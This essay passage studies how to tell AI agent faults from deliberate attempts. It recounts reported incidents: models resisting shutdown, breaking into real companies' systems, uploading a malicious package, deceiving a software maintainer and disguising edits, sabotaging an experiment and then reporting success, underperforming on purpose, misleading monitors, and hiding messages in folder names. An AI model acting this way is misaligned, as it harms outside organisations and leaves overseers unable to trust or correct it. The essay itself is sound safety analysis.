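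The experiment is strong evidence against a survival drive in these models, but weaker evidence that they merely misunderstood. The instruction in the second version was fairly clear, yet Gemini sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or remove its permission to run. A reader of the Google DeepMind post pointed out that someone who is taking a maths quiz and has agreed to let a visitor take his pen would not normally hide it. Another reader argued that such resistance is the real worry, because being switched off interferes with almost any goal, so an agent could resist without any wish to survive.

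Google DeepMind concludes that the results point to a risk of accidents rather than misalignment, which it takes to mean a model pursuing its own agenda. Under the broader definition used here, an agent that sabotages a shutdown to finish a set of arithmetic problems is misaligned, because its user did not want it to do that.

By a standard rule of thumb, an agent that complies in all of 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 3 in 1,000. A company that ran a million such agents could then see up to 3,000 of them resist.

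### Anecdotes and loose wording

Researchers may also see attempts because they expect to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with efforts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would interpret for wild chimpanzees. But when he recorded Nim's exchanges with the trainers and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim seemed to produce signs almost at random until he got what he wanted. One famous 16-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated demands for an orange.

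Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the AI research. In a widely repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, and lied to him so that he would solve a test meant to keep out robots. Less often mentioned is that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Other experiments give a model two conflicting instructions inside a sinister story, then report that it sometimes follows the wrong one. A model might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better, but nobody would consider that a threat.

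They also object to counting ambiguous behaviour as cheating. One study of models playing chess against a strong program classed some unexpected moves as hacks, although the model may simply have played badly. But they accept the study's finding that o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its games.

Palisade Research concedes part of this criticism. It says that most such experiments are existence proofs, which show that a model can behave in some way under some conditions but reveal less about when and why. The criticism applies most strongly to invented scenarios and less to cases where an agent attacks a real company that no researcher included in the scenario. Most of those cases came to light a year after the paper. Summerfield and his co-authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and in August 2026 the institute had to report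 an incident of its own.

### Random errors and consistent ones

If an agent is pursuing a forbidden goal, one might expect its failures to point in the same direction, while a muddled agent's failures should vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same tasks at least 30 times each and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

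Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. If the correct answer is 10, a model that always says 14 has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 16. A model that says 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias, but its variance is 16, so its mean squared error is also 16. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

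Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers expect that future AI failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

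These results are good evidence about ordinary mistakes, but they are less useful for judging an escape attempt, because most of the tasks had a correct answer and none gave the model a reason to break out of anything. An agent can also behave inconsistently while pursuing a constant aim. The six plotters on the quay at Sarajevo, for example, acted very incoherently, though all of them had come to kill the Archduke.

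The researchers believe their tasks rewarded the right thing, and they make an important exception for training that rewards the wrong thing. In that case, they worry that consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking into parts of their environment, so the exception may apply to its agents.

### Anthropic changes its mind

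After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Each model was looking for a secret hidden on a fictional company's machine. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open.

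Four of the runs used Claude Opus 4.7. It found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, broke in and copied user data. It recognised that the company was real but carried on. An internal research model broke into a stranger's system after its own target went offline, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. It worked hard to do this, even looking for cryptocurrency to pay for the phone number it needed to open an email account. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and one leaked passwords that the model used to get into a security company's database. Early on, the model had written in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, and "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet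 must be fake, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It thought the models had believed, arguably with good reason, that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Some of the press took a similar view. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blamed the supply chain for tests, because one outside company had built all the environments involved.

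In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. When its researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, the copies classed 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly classed the evidence that way in about 1 per cent of its steps. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence to justify carrying on.

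This is close to the mistake of classifying an attack as an ordinary malfunction, and Anthropic corrected it within six weeks. But it was not dismissal in the sense used here, because the agents had succeeded and Anthropic never suggested they were too incompetent to matter.

Anthropic's own choices had also contributed. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on impossible tasks that rewarded accepting failure. It released the other, mainly because its employees found it more usable and safety tests showed only a small difference between the two. Anthropic now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. Both the model's training and the test setup were therefore faulty, but that doesn't make the model's behaviour an accident.

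### "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks"

On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had gone beyond the scope of one of its hacking tests. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute ran seven models 122 times in all and found 19 such actions in 10 runs. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

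In the worst incident, Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a real open-source program, invented online identities and pressed one of them to accept malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code and the institute found no evidence of harm to anyone, so this was a failed attempt in the ordinary sense.

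The agents did not have to escape, because the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The institute had also switched off the developers' safeguards, and some of its prompts contained errors. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She sees the behaviour as a new form of reward hacking, and thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the decisions of the people who gave an agent its tools and its task.

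Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming, put more weight on the agents' choices. They repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorised when those routes looked useful. He argued that the problem is probably hard to fix, because several developers have had it despite "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent it.

Mitchell is right that nobody should be surprised when a hacking test produces hacking. But that doesn't explain why an agent would disguise what it had done, and in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. Hobbhahn's argument also has a gap, because the developers may share a way of testing as well as a flaw in their models. They all give agents difficult hacking tasks with the safeguards off. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre,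 thought that people were lumping together quite different failures and that these failures shared a lack of monitoring.

### Incidents that users posted

Hacking tests are unusual, so evidence from everyday use would help. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, collected posts on the social network X that contained screenshots of conversations with AI systems or links to them. Among more than 183,420 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026, they identified 698 incidents, including cases where agents ignored direct instructions, got round safeguards or lied to users. Some coding agents evaded controls meant to stop them from deleting files, and users lost important work.

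Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives about 0.4 per cent, but this is not the rate at which agents misbehave. The researchers searched for words connected with scheming, and people are much more likely to post a conversation in which an agent lied than one in which it fixed a spreadsheet, so the percentage could be far too high as a share of all conversations. The count of 698 is probably far too low, because most users never post anything. Screenshots are also easier to fake than links to the original conversation.

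Shaffer Shane and colleagues also counted a broad category, "scheming-related" behaviour, which includes going against a user's wishes without hiding it. An agent that misread an instruction could produce much the same screenshot as one that ignored it.

Monthly incidents in the collection rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But people may also have been using more agents, or giving them longer tasks, so the rise does not show that any particular agent had become worse. The collection is better evidence that such incidents happen outside the laboratory than of how often or why they happen.

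### Poor work that was not inability

In the incidents so far, the agents did too much, but an agent can also fail deliberately by doing too little, which looks exactly like incompetence. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics, then told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model did worse than it had without that warning, and wrote in its recorded reasoning that it needed to underperform.

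Without such an admission, a deliberate drop in performance is hard to detect. Suppose a developer gives a model two equally hard sets of coding tasks, presenting the first as research on making models more capable and the second as safety research. The model completes 20 per cent of the first set but only 15 per cent of the second.

The model fails 85 of every 100 tasks presented as safety research, and it would have failed 80 of them anyway. The framing therefore accounts for only 5 of the 85 failures, or one in seventeen. A reviewer looking at one failure at a time would be unlikely to notice this effect. If they put every failure down to inability, they would be right sixteen times out of seventeen but would miss every failure the framing caused.

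In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that a model deliberately sabotaged its work in a simulation. They put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in charge of a fictional experiment that its character had already objected to. In one run, it secretly replaced a crucial file with zeros, so the experiment ran normally but did nothing. It then reported that all had gone well, and admitted what it had done only when a colleague asked directly. The wrong file would have looked like a mistake without the model's recorded reasoning, in which it wrote that cancelling the job would alert people and that it should "intervene subtly".

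Summerfield and colleagues' criticism of contrived stories applies here, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour. In 12 of 20 runs, Gemini's output also mentioned that the model might be in a test.

### Tests that can separate the two

The easiest way to tell a fault from an attempt is to clarify the agent's instructions and see whether it stops. Anthropic's researchers replayed the Opus 4.7 incident from the moment when the model found the real company. With nothing changed, the model went on to use the company's site in 69 per cent of replays. Stronger evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate, which was 67 per cent. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted cut it to 23 per cent, mostly harmless browsing, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The model seems to have been mistaken about what it was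 permitted to do, which suggests a fault, although it had done little to check.

Mythos 5 responded differently. Just before it committed to uploading the package, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it admitted this from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it went ahead with the upload about 45 per cent of the time with or without them. Only a direct statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route, and it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of those replays. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it 90 per cent of the time when given immediately before the decision, but only 40 per cent when given three steps earlier.

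An agent that carries on after a clear prohibition has shown that it will cross a limit it has been told about. If the agent stops, the test can't establish whether it had misunderstood earlier or had understood and stopped only when someone spelled the rule out.

A single run can mislead in either direction, so developers should also repeat it. In July Anthropic was encouraged that its internal research model had stopped attacking when it recognised a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. Repetition also revealed that Gemini covertly sabotaged the fictional experiment in 11 of 20 runs. But 20 runs is a small sample, and a model that behaved well in all of them could still misbehave up to about 16 per cent of the time.

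Repeated testing matters most when an incident looks like a one-off. Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts and found only the same four incidents at that level of severity. Few of those runs can have combined an impossible task with an open route to the internet, so the scan doesn't show how often models misbehave under those conditions. When Anthropic simulated a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the models. The models also did serious harm only after concluding that something about their situation was fake, and this time they were right.

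Another test is to remove the obstacle. Gemini stopped resisting shutdown when Google DeepMind let it finish its maths first. Anthropic gave its internal research model a command for abandoning the exercise without penalty. In every replay, the model used the command within four steps of finding that its target had gone offline. This suggests that it had attacked strangers because it could neither finish the exercise nor leave it. Removing the obstacle is also an easy fix for developers, but it won't help when an agent has an honest way to finish and still uses a forbidden one, as happened in some of the British runs.

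Comparing an agent's results under different stated purposes works best when the misbehaviour is poor performance. An agent that fails equally often whatever the purpose is most likely unable to do the tasks, but inability can't explain results that fall only when the agent has a reason to object. The tasks have to be equally hard under each purpose, and there have to be enough of them, since a gap of five percentage points would be easy to miss in a few dozen tasks.

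A model's recorded reasoning is the most direct evidence of its intent, and often the only evidence that distinguishes a mistake from a plan. But a model may leave out what influenced it, or write a justification for what it was going to do anyway. In 13 per cent of its answers to researchers' questions, Mythos 5 admitted that its actions might be causing real harm. The figure was 27 per cent when the researchers told it that the answer was private. Anthropic also used tools that try to read a model's internal activity. In 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, one tool detected signs that the model was treating them as real. Anthropic calls this evidence weak because the tool's output is sometimes made up.

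Mythos 5's explanations also misled the software meant to catch its misbehaviour. When one of Anthropic's monitors could read the model's reasoning, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about half of them.

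## How should a failed attempt be judged?

An investigator can judge a failed attempt more fairly by looking first at what the attacker did, and then at how well he did it. The US Secret Service, which protects the president, has recommended roughly this approach since the 1990s. Two organisations now take a similar approach to AI agents.

### Assassins and people who came close

*Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1998), a guide for American police, explains the method. It draws on a study of all 83 people known to the Secret Service to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996. Sixteen acted in groups and the rest alone, and the president was the target in 25 of the 74 incidents. The researchers collected court, police and medical records and interviewed 24 of the 83.

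Only 43 of the 83 mounted an attack. The other 40 were what Fein and Vossekuil call near-lethal approachers, people who seemed to be preparing an attack and might have carried it out if nobody had intervened. They had typically got a weapon and travelled to a place where they expected to find the target. The study counts them alongside the successful assassins because it is about how people come to attack, whatever the result.

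Few of the 83 had formal weapons training, and few had been arrested for violent crime. They ranged in age from 16 to 73, and almost half had been to college. Even most of those who were mentally ill could plan. Most had prepared in some of the same ways, such as finding out where the target would be, getting a weapon and studying the security. According to *Preventing Assassination*, another report from the project, more than 40 per cent had taken an interest in assassination beforehand.

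Direct threats were a poor guide to who would attack, since none of the 43 attackers had sent one to the target. But two-thirds of the assassins and near-lethal approachers had said or written something that suggested they were considering an attack, often to relatives, friends or colleagues, or in a diary.

Arthur Bremer's diary suggests that he first meant to shoot President Richard Nixon. He failed to get into position during Nixon's visit to Ottawa, so he turned to George Wallace, the Alabama governor then running for president, and shot him in 1972. An officer who had known about Ottawa might have concluded, quite possibly correctly, that Bremer couldn't get near a president, but Bremer was still able to shoot Wallace.

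The guide tells investigators to presume that somebody who has only shown an odd interest in an official is harmless, and to look for evidence that he isn't. If he has also tried to get a weapon or has breached security, they should presume that he would attack given the chance, and look for an innocent explanation. His skill doesn't affect which presumption applies.

The Secret Service still considers skill. One of the guide's questions is whether the person could plan and carry out an attack, and Police1's *How the Secret Service investigates threats before they become attacks* describes every case as starting with both intent and capability. But under the guide's rules, doubts about someone's ability are not enough to dismiss a gun and a trip to the governor's office.

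The study has an obvious weakness because it includes only people who attacked or nearly did. Plenty of people read about assassins, follow politicians around and own guns without hurting anybody, and the study can't show how many. Motives may also change over time. Many of the original 83 wanted attention or fame, but Ontic's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015* reports that almost none of the 58 attackers in a follow-up study did.

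### METR's two scales

METR, one of the two organisations that examined the Hugging Face attack, scores agents' misbehaviour on two scales, overreach and deception. Its *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach as how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox. Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or hide what it had done, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence.

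Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. Higher up, it evades routine security or monitoring. In the highest, it resists people investigating it or trying to shut it down.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. Twenty-five involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if developers had applied it.

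That finding is less reassuring about more capable agents. METR also had a researcher work inside Anthropic and play a misbehaving agent, and the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so METR thinks current models, whose reasoning developers can read, would find it very hard to do the same. But a monitor has to interpret that reasoning correctly, and Claude Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

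The 44 cases are not a representative sample. METR picked 18 from its own tests because they were interesting, and companies supplied two anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more than its competitors. METR cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report. Failed attempts are probably underrepresented too. METR found more than 100 solutions in its tests that it judged to be cheating, and says there were likely other attempts that failed.

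METR's scores partly reflect an agent's skill as well as its conduct. Within each tier, an AI model scores overreach by how hard it would be for a human to achieve the same thing, and deception by how hard it would be to discover. A clumsy attempt may therefore score lower than a clever one with the same aim. This makes sense for estimating what today's agents could get away with, but a developer worried about the next model should also record what the agent was trying to do.

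### Warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, has adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of serious threats. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026) distinguishes indicators from indications. An indicator is a type of behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred.

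The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation, and gradually losing good behaviour. The warning level depends mainly on where such behaviour has appeared, how often, and whether people can still control it.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
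| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have broken down, corrective measures don't work and there is large-scale harm |

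In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A*, a staff member explains that the levels should help policymakers see when to pause, take stock and intervene.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that summer at Level 2. It treats the British agent's attempt to trick a software maintainer as the most concerning because of the methods the agent used, even though that attempt failed and the attack on Hugging Face succeeded.

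Level 2 may still be too low. IST found three indicators in the British case, which is one of the signs of Level 4, and the agent had tried to hide what it was doing. If a case must show every sign of Level 4, Level 2 is defensible, because such incidents were not yet widespread. IST does not specify in its summary of the levels whether one sign is enough.

The levels are also of limited use to an engineer handling a single alert at night, because they describe how far a problem has spread, while she needs to know whether to stop a particular test.

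### How agents differ from plotters

Bremer failed in Ottawa and later shot Wallace himself, but an agent that fails may never run again. Another run of the same model can come up with the same idea independently, or a different model can use what the first one left behind. On 19 July 2026, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different model from those that had attacked Hugging Face found key material and code for forging credentials that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, the company's shared package store. The new agents used them to regain administrator control. Ending one agent's run therefore does much less than arresting a lone bomber, and a developer who wants to know whether an attempt has been repeated has to check every run of the model and every other model with access to the same system.

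The next model is also usually more capable, even if it has learned nothing from the failure. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that, according to OpenAI, earlier models had met the same sandbox obstacle as the agents in the July attack and given up. An investigator should expect AI agents to improve unless she has a reason not to, whereas she would need a reason, such as a new accomplice, to expect a human plotter to improve.

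A developer may run an agent thousands of times, and each run is another chance for an attempt. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9 per cent of coding sessions in a public dataset. At that rate, 100,000 sessions would include 1,900 such cases. A developer therefore has to consider all the runs together, although a police officer might reasonably think that one inept attacker will never succeed.

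Training can reinforce a forbidden method by rewarding it, as OpenAI's training sometimes did. An attempt during training therefore needs a more urgent response than the same attempt during a test, because a model normally doesn't learn from its test score.

Unlike the police, developers can read an agent's recorded reasoning, replay its decision under different conditions, retrain the model or switch it off, all without a warrant. Pausing an agent doesn't imprison anybody, so it should require much less evidence than an arrest. It is harder to tell whether an agent's forbidden act was deliberate than a person's, but the developer can partly make up for this by stopping the agent first and settling that question afterwards.

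But a repair may remove only the route people have noticed. On OpenAI's first message board, agents had left each other notes in files. Within days of the company's repairs, they were writing messages in folder names instead.

### Six questions

These methods and differences suggest a short list of questions to ask after a failed attempt, in this order:

1. What was the attacker trying to do?
2. Did the attacker recognise a limit and go past it?
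3. Has the attempt been repeated, by the same person or by others in the same network, or in other runs of the same or a related model?
4. What stopped it?
5. Would the same barrier stop a more capable attacker?
6. Who has the authority to halt the activity, and do they know about it?

The first three questions are about conduct, and the attacker's skill becomes relevant only at the fourth. If only his own mistake stopped him, the answer to the fifth is no. If nobody can answer one of the first three and pausing would cause little disruption, it is best to pause and find out.

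The second question is often the hardest to answer about an agent, but sometimes it is easy. The Institute for Security and Technology describes an internal OpenAI model that was explicitly told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could post them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It might have misjudged how much the instruction mattered, but it is very unlikely to have confused GitHub with Slack.

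The table applies the questions to two cases. The first is the alert that OpenAI received on 27 June 2026, assessed using only what its staff knew or could have checked that day. The second is an invented suspect who has told people in a bar several times that he will kill the state governor, but has no gun, car or money.

| Question | Alert of 27 June | Man in the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Apparently to find a way into other machines on OpenAI's research network | To kill the governor, if he means it |
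| Limit recognised? | Unknown, but the agents' recorded reasoning might have shown it | Yes, but nearly everyone knows that murder is illegal |
| Repeated? | Yes; many agents were using the message board, and another team had seen similar activity in May | Only the words; police find no purchases, travel or visits |
| What stopped it? | Nothing that OpenAI reports; its tool detected the scan | Nothing, because he has not started |
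| Will the barrier hold? | There was no known barrier to rely on | Only until he gets a gun and a lift |
| Who can halt it? | On-call staff could advise, but OpenAI does not say who had the final decision | Police can interview him, and a prosecutor may be able to charge him |

Given these answers, OpenAI should have paused the run on 27 June, kept the logs and found out why the agents were scanning its network before letting them continue. Staff did not need to decide that the agents were malicious before doing this. Scanning is normal in a hacking test only on machines the agent has permission to attack, and OpenAI does not suggest that its own research network was one of the targets.

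It is easy to write questions that lead to the right answer when the outcome is already known. A fairer test would apply them to all of OpenAI's alerts from that summer and count how many harmless runs they would have stopped. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to do that.

The police should also look into the man in the bar, since Fein and Vossekuil advise investigating every threat. But they should presume that he is harmless and close the case if a short inquiry finds nothing more. He has taken no step towards an attack, which is a better reason to presume this than his ineptitude. Suppose he then buys a rifle and travels to the governor's office, but forgets the ammunition. He looks even more inept than before, but the police should now presume that he is dangerous until they have good evidence that he isn't.

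Investigators should not test a suspect by having an informant offer him a gun and a large sum of money. As the Newburgh case showed, that could produce an attempt by someone who would otherwise never have made one.

### The cost of false alarms

American officials intervene each year with thousands of people who show an unusual interest in a public figure, and very few of the cases that reach them end in an attack. Fein and Vossekuil still want investigators to err on the side of safety. That is reasonable when an inquiry means a few phone calls and a polite visit, but less reasonable when it means months of surveillance. Even an interview can make some people's mental condition worse.

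With AI agents, the main burden may be the time people spend reading alerts. Suppose a developer carries out 100,000 runs a week, and an agent deliberately crosses a limit in 100 of them. A monitor catches 95 of these but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 99,900 runs, adding 999 false alarms. Only about 9 per cent of the 1,094 alerts are correct.

If the software automatically pauses each flagged run for an hour, the developer loses 1,094 hours of running time across 100,000 runs, which is probably bearable. But if a person spends half an hour on each alert, the reviews take 547 hours, a full working week for about 14 people. Those reviewers will see more than ten false alarms for every real one, and may start dismissing alerts without checking them properly.

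A developer can pause single runs on weak evidence, but needs a quick way to choose which alerts people should read first. Software could first try to answer the questions about aim and limits. Repeated attempts, and any attempt that no barrier stopped, should go to a person immediately. Halting a whole training run is much more expensive and needs better evidence, such as the same forbidden attempt in several separate runs.

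### When to close a case

Fein and Vossekuil say an investigator can close a case when she can explain why the person seemed to be a threat, document changes in his thinking and behaviour that remove the original concern, and explain why he is unlikely to be a threat in future. Neither a long silence nor a failed attempt would meet the second condition.

By this standard, OpenAI's case was still open when the company resumed its cyber tests on 7 July 2026, because it reported repairs to Artifactory, but not to the agents or their tasks. To close the case, OpenAI would have had to find out why the agents went beyond their task, change the model, its training or the tests in response, and rerun the situation many times to check that the behaviour had stopped. The reruns would also have had to include other possible routes, since a model that fails to use a blocked route may still be looking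 for another.

If a developer can't change the model, or can't tell whether the change has worked, it could continue only with barriers that would hold if the agent tried again, and with somebody watching who has the authority to stop it.

Fein and Vossekuil advise keeping the records of a closed case for at least several years, in case the same person draws attention again. A developer should also keep records of closed cases, and reopen a case whenever a more capable model gets access to the same system, because the earlier tests can't show what that model will do.
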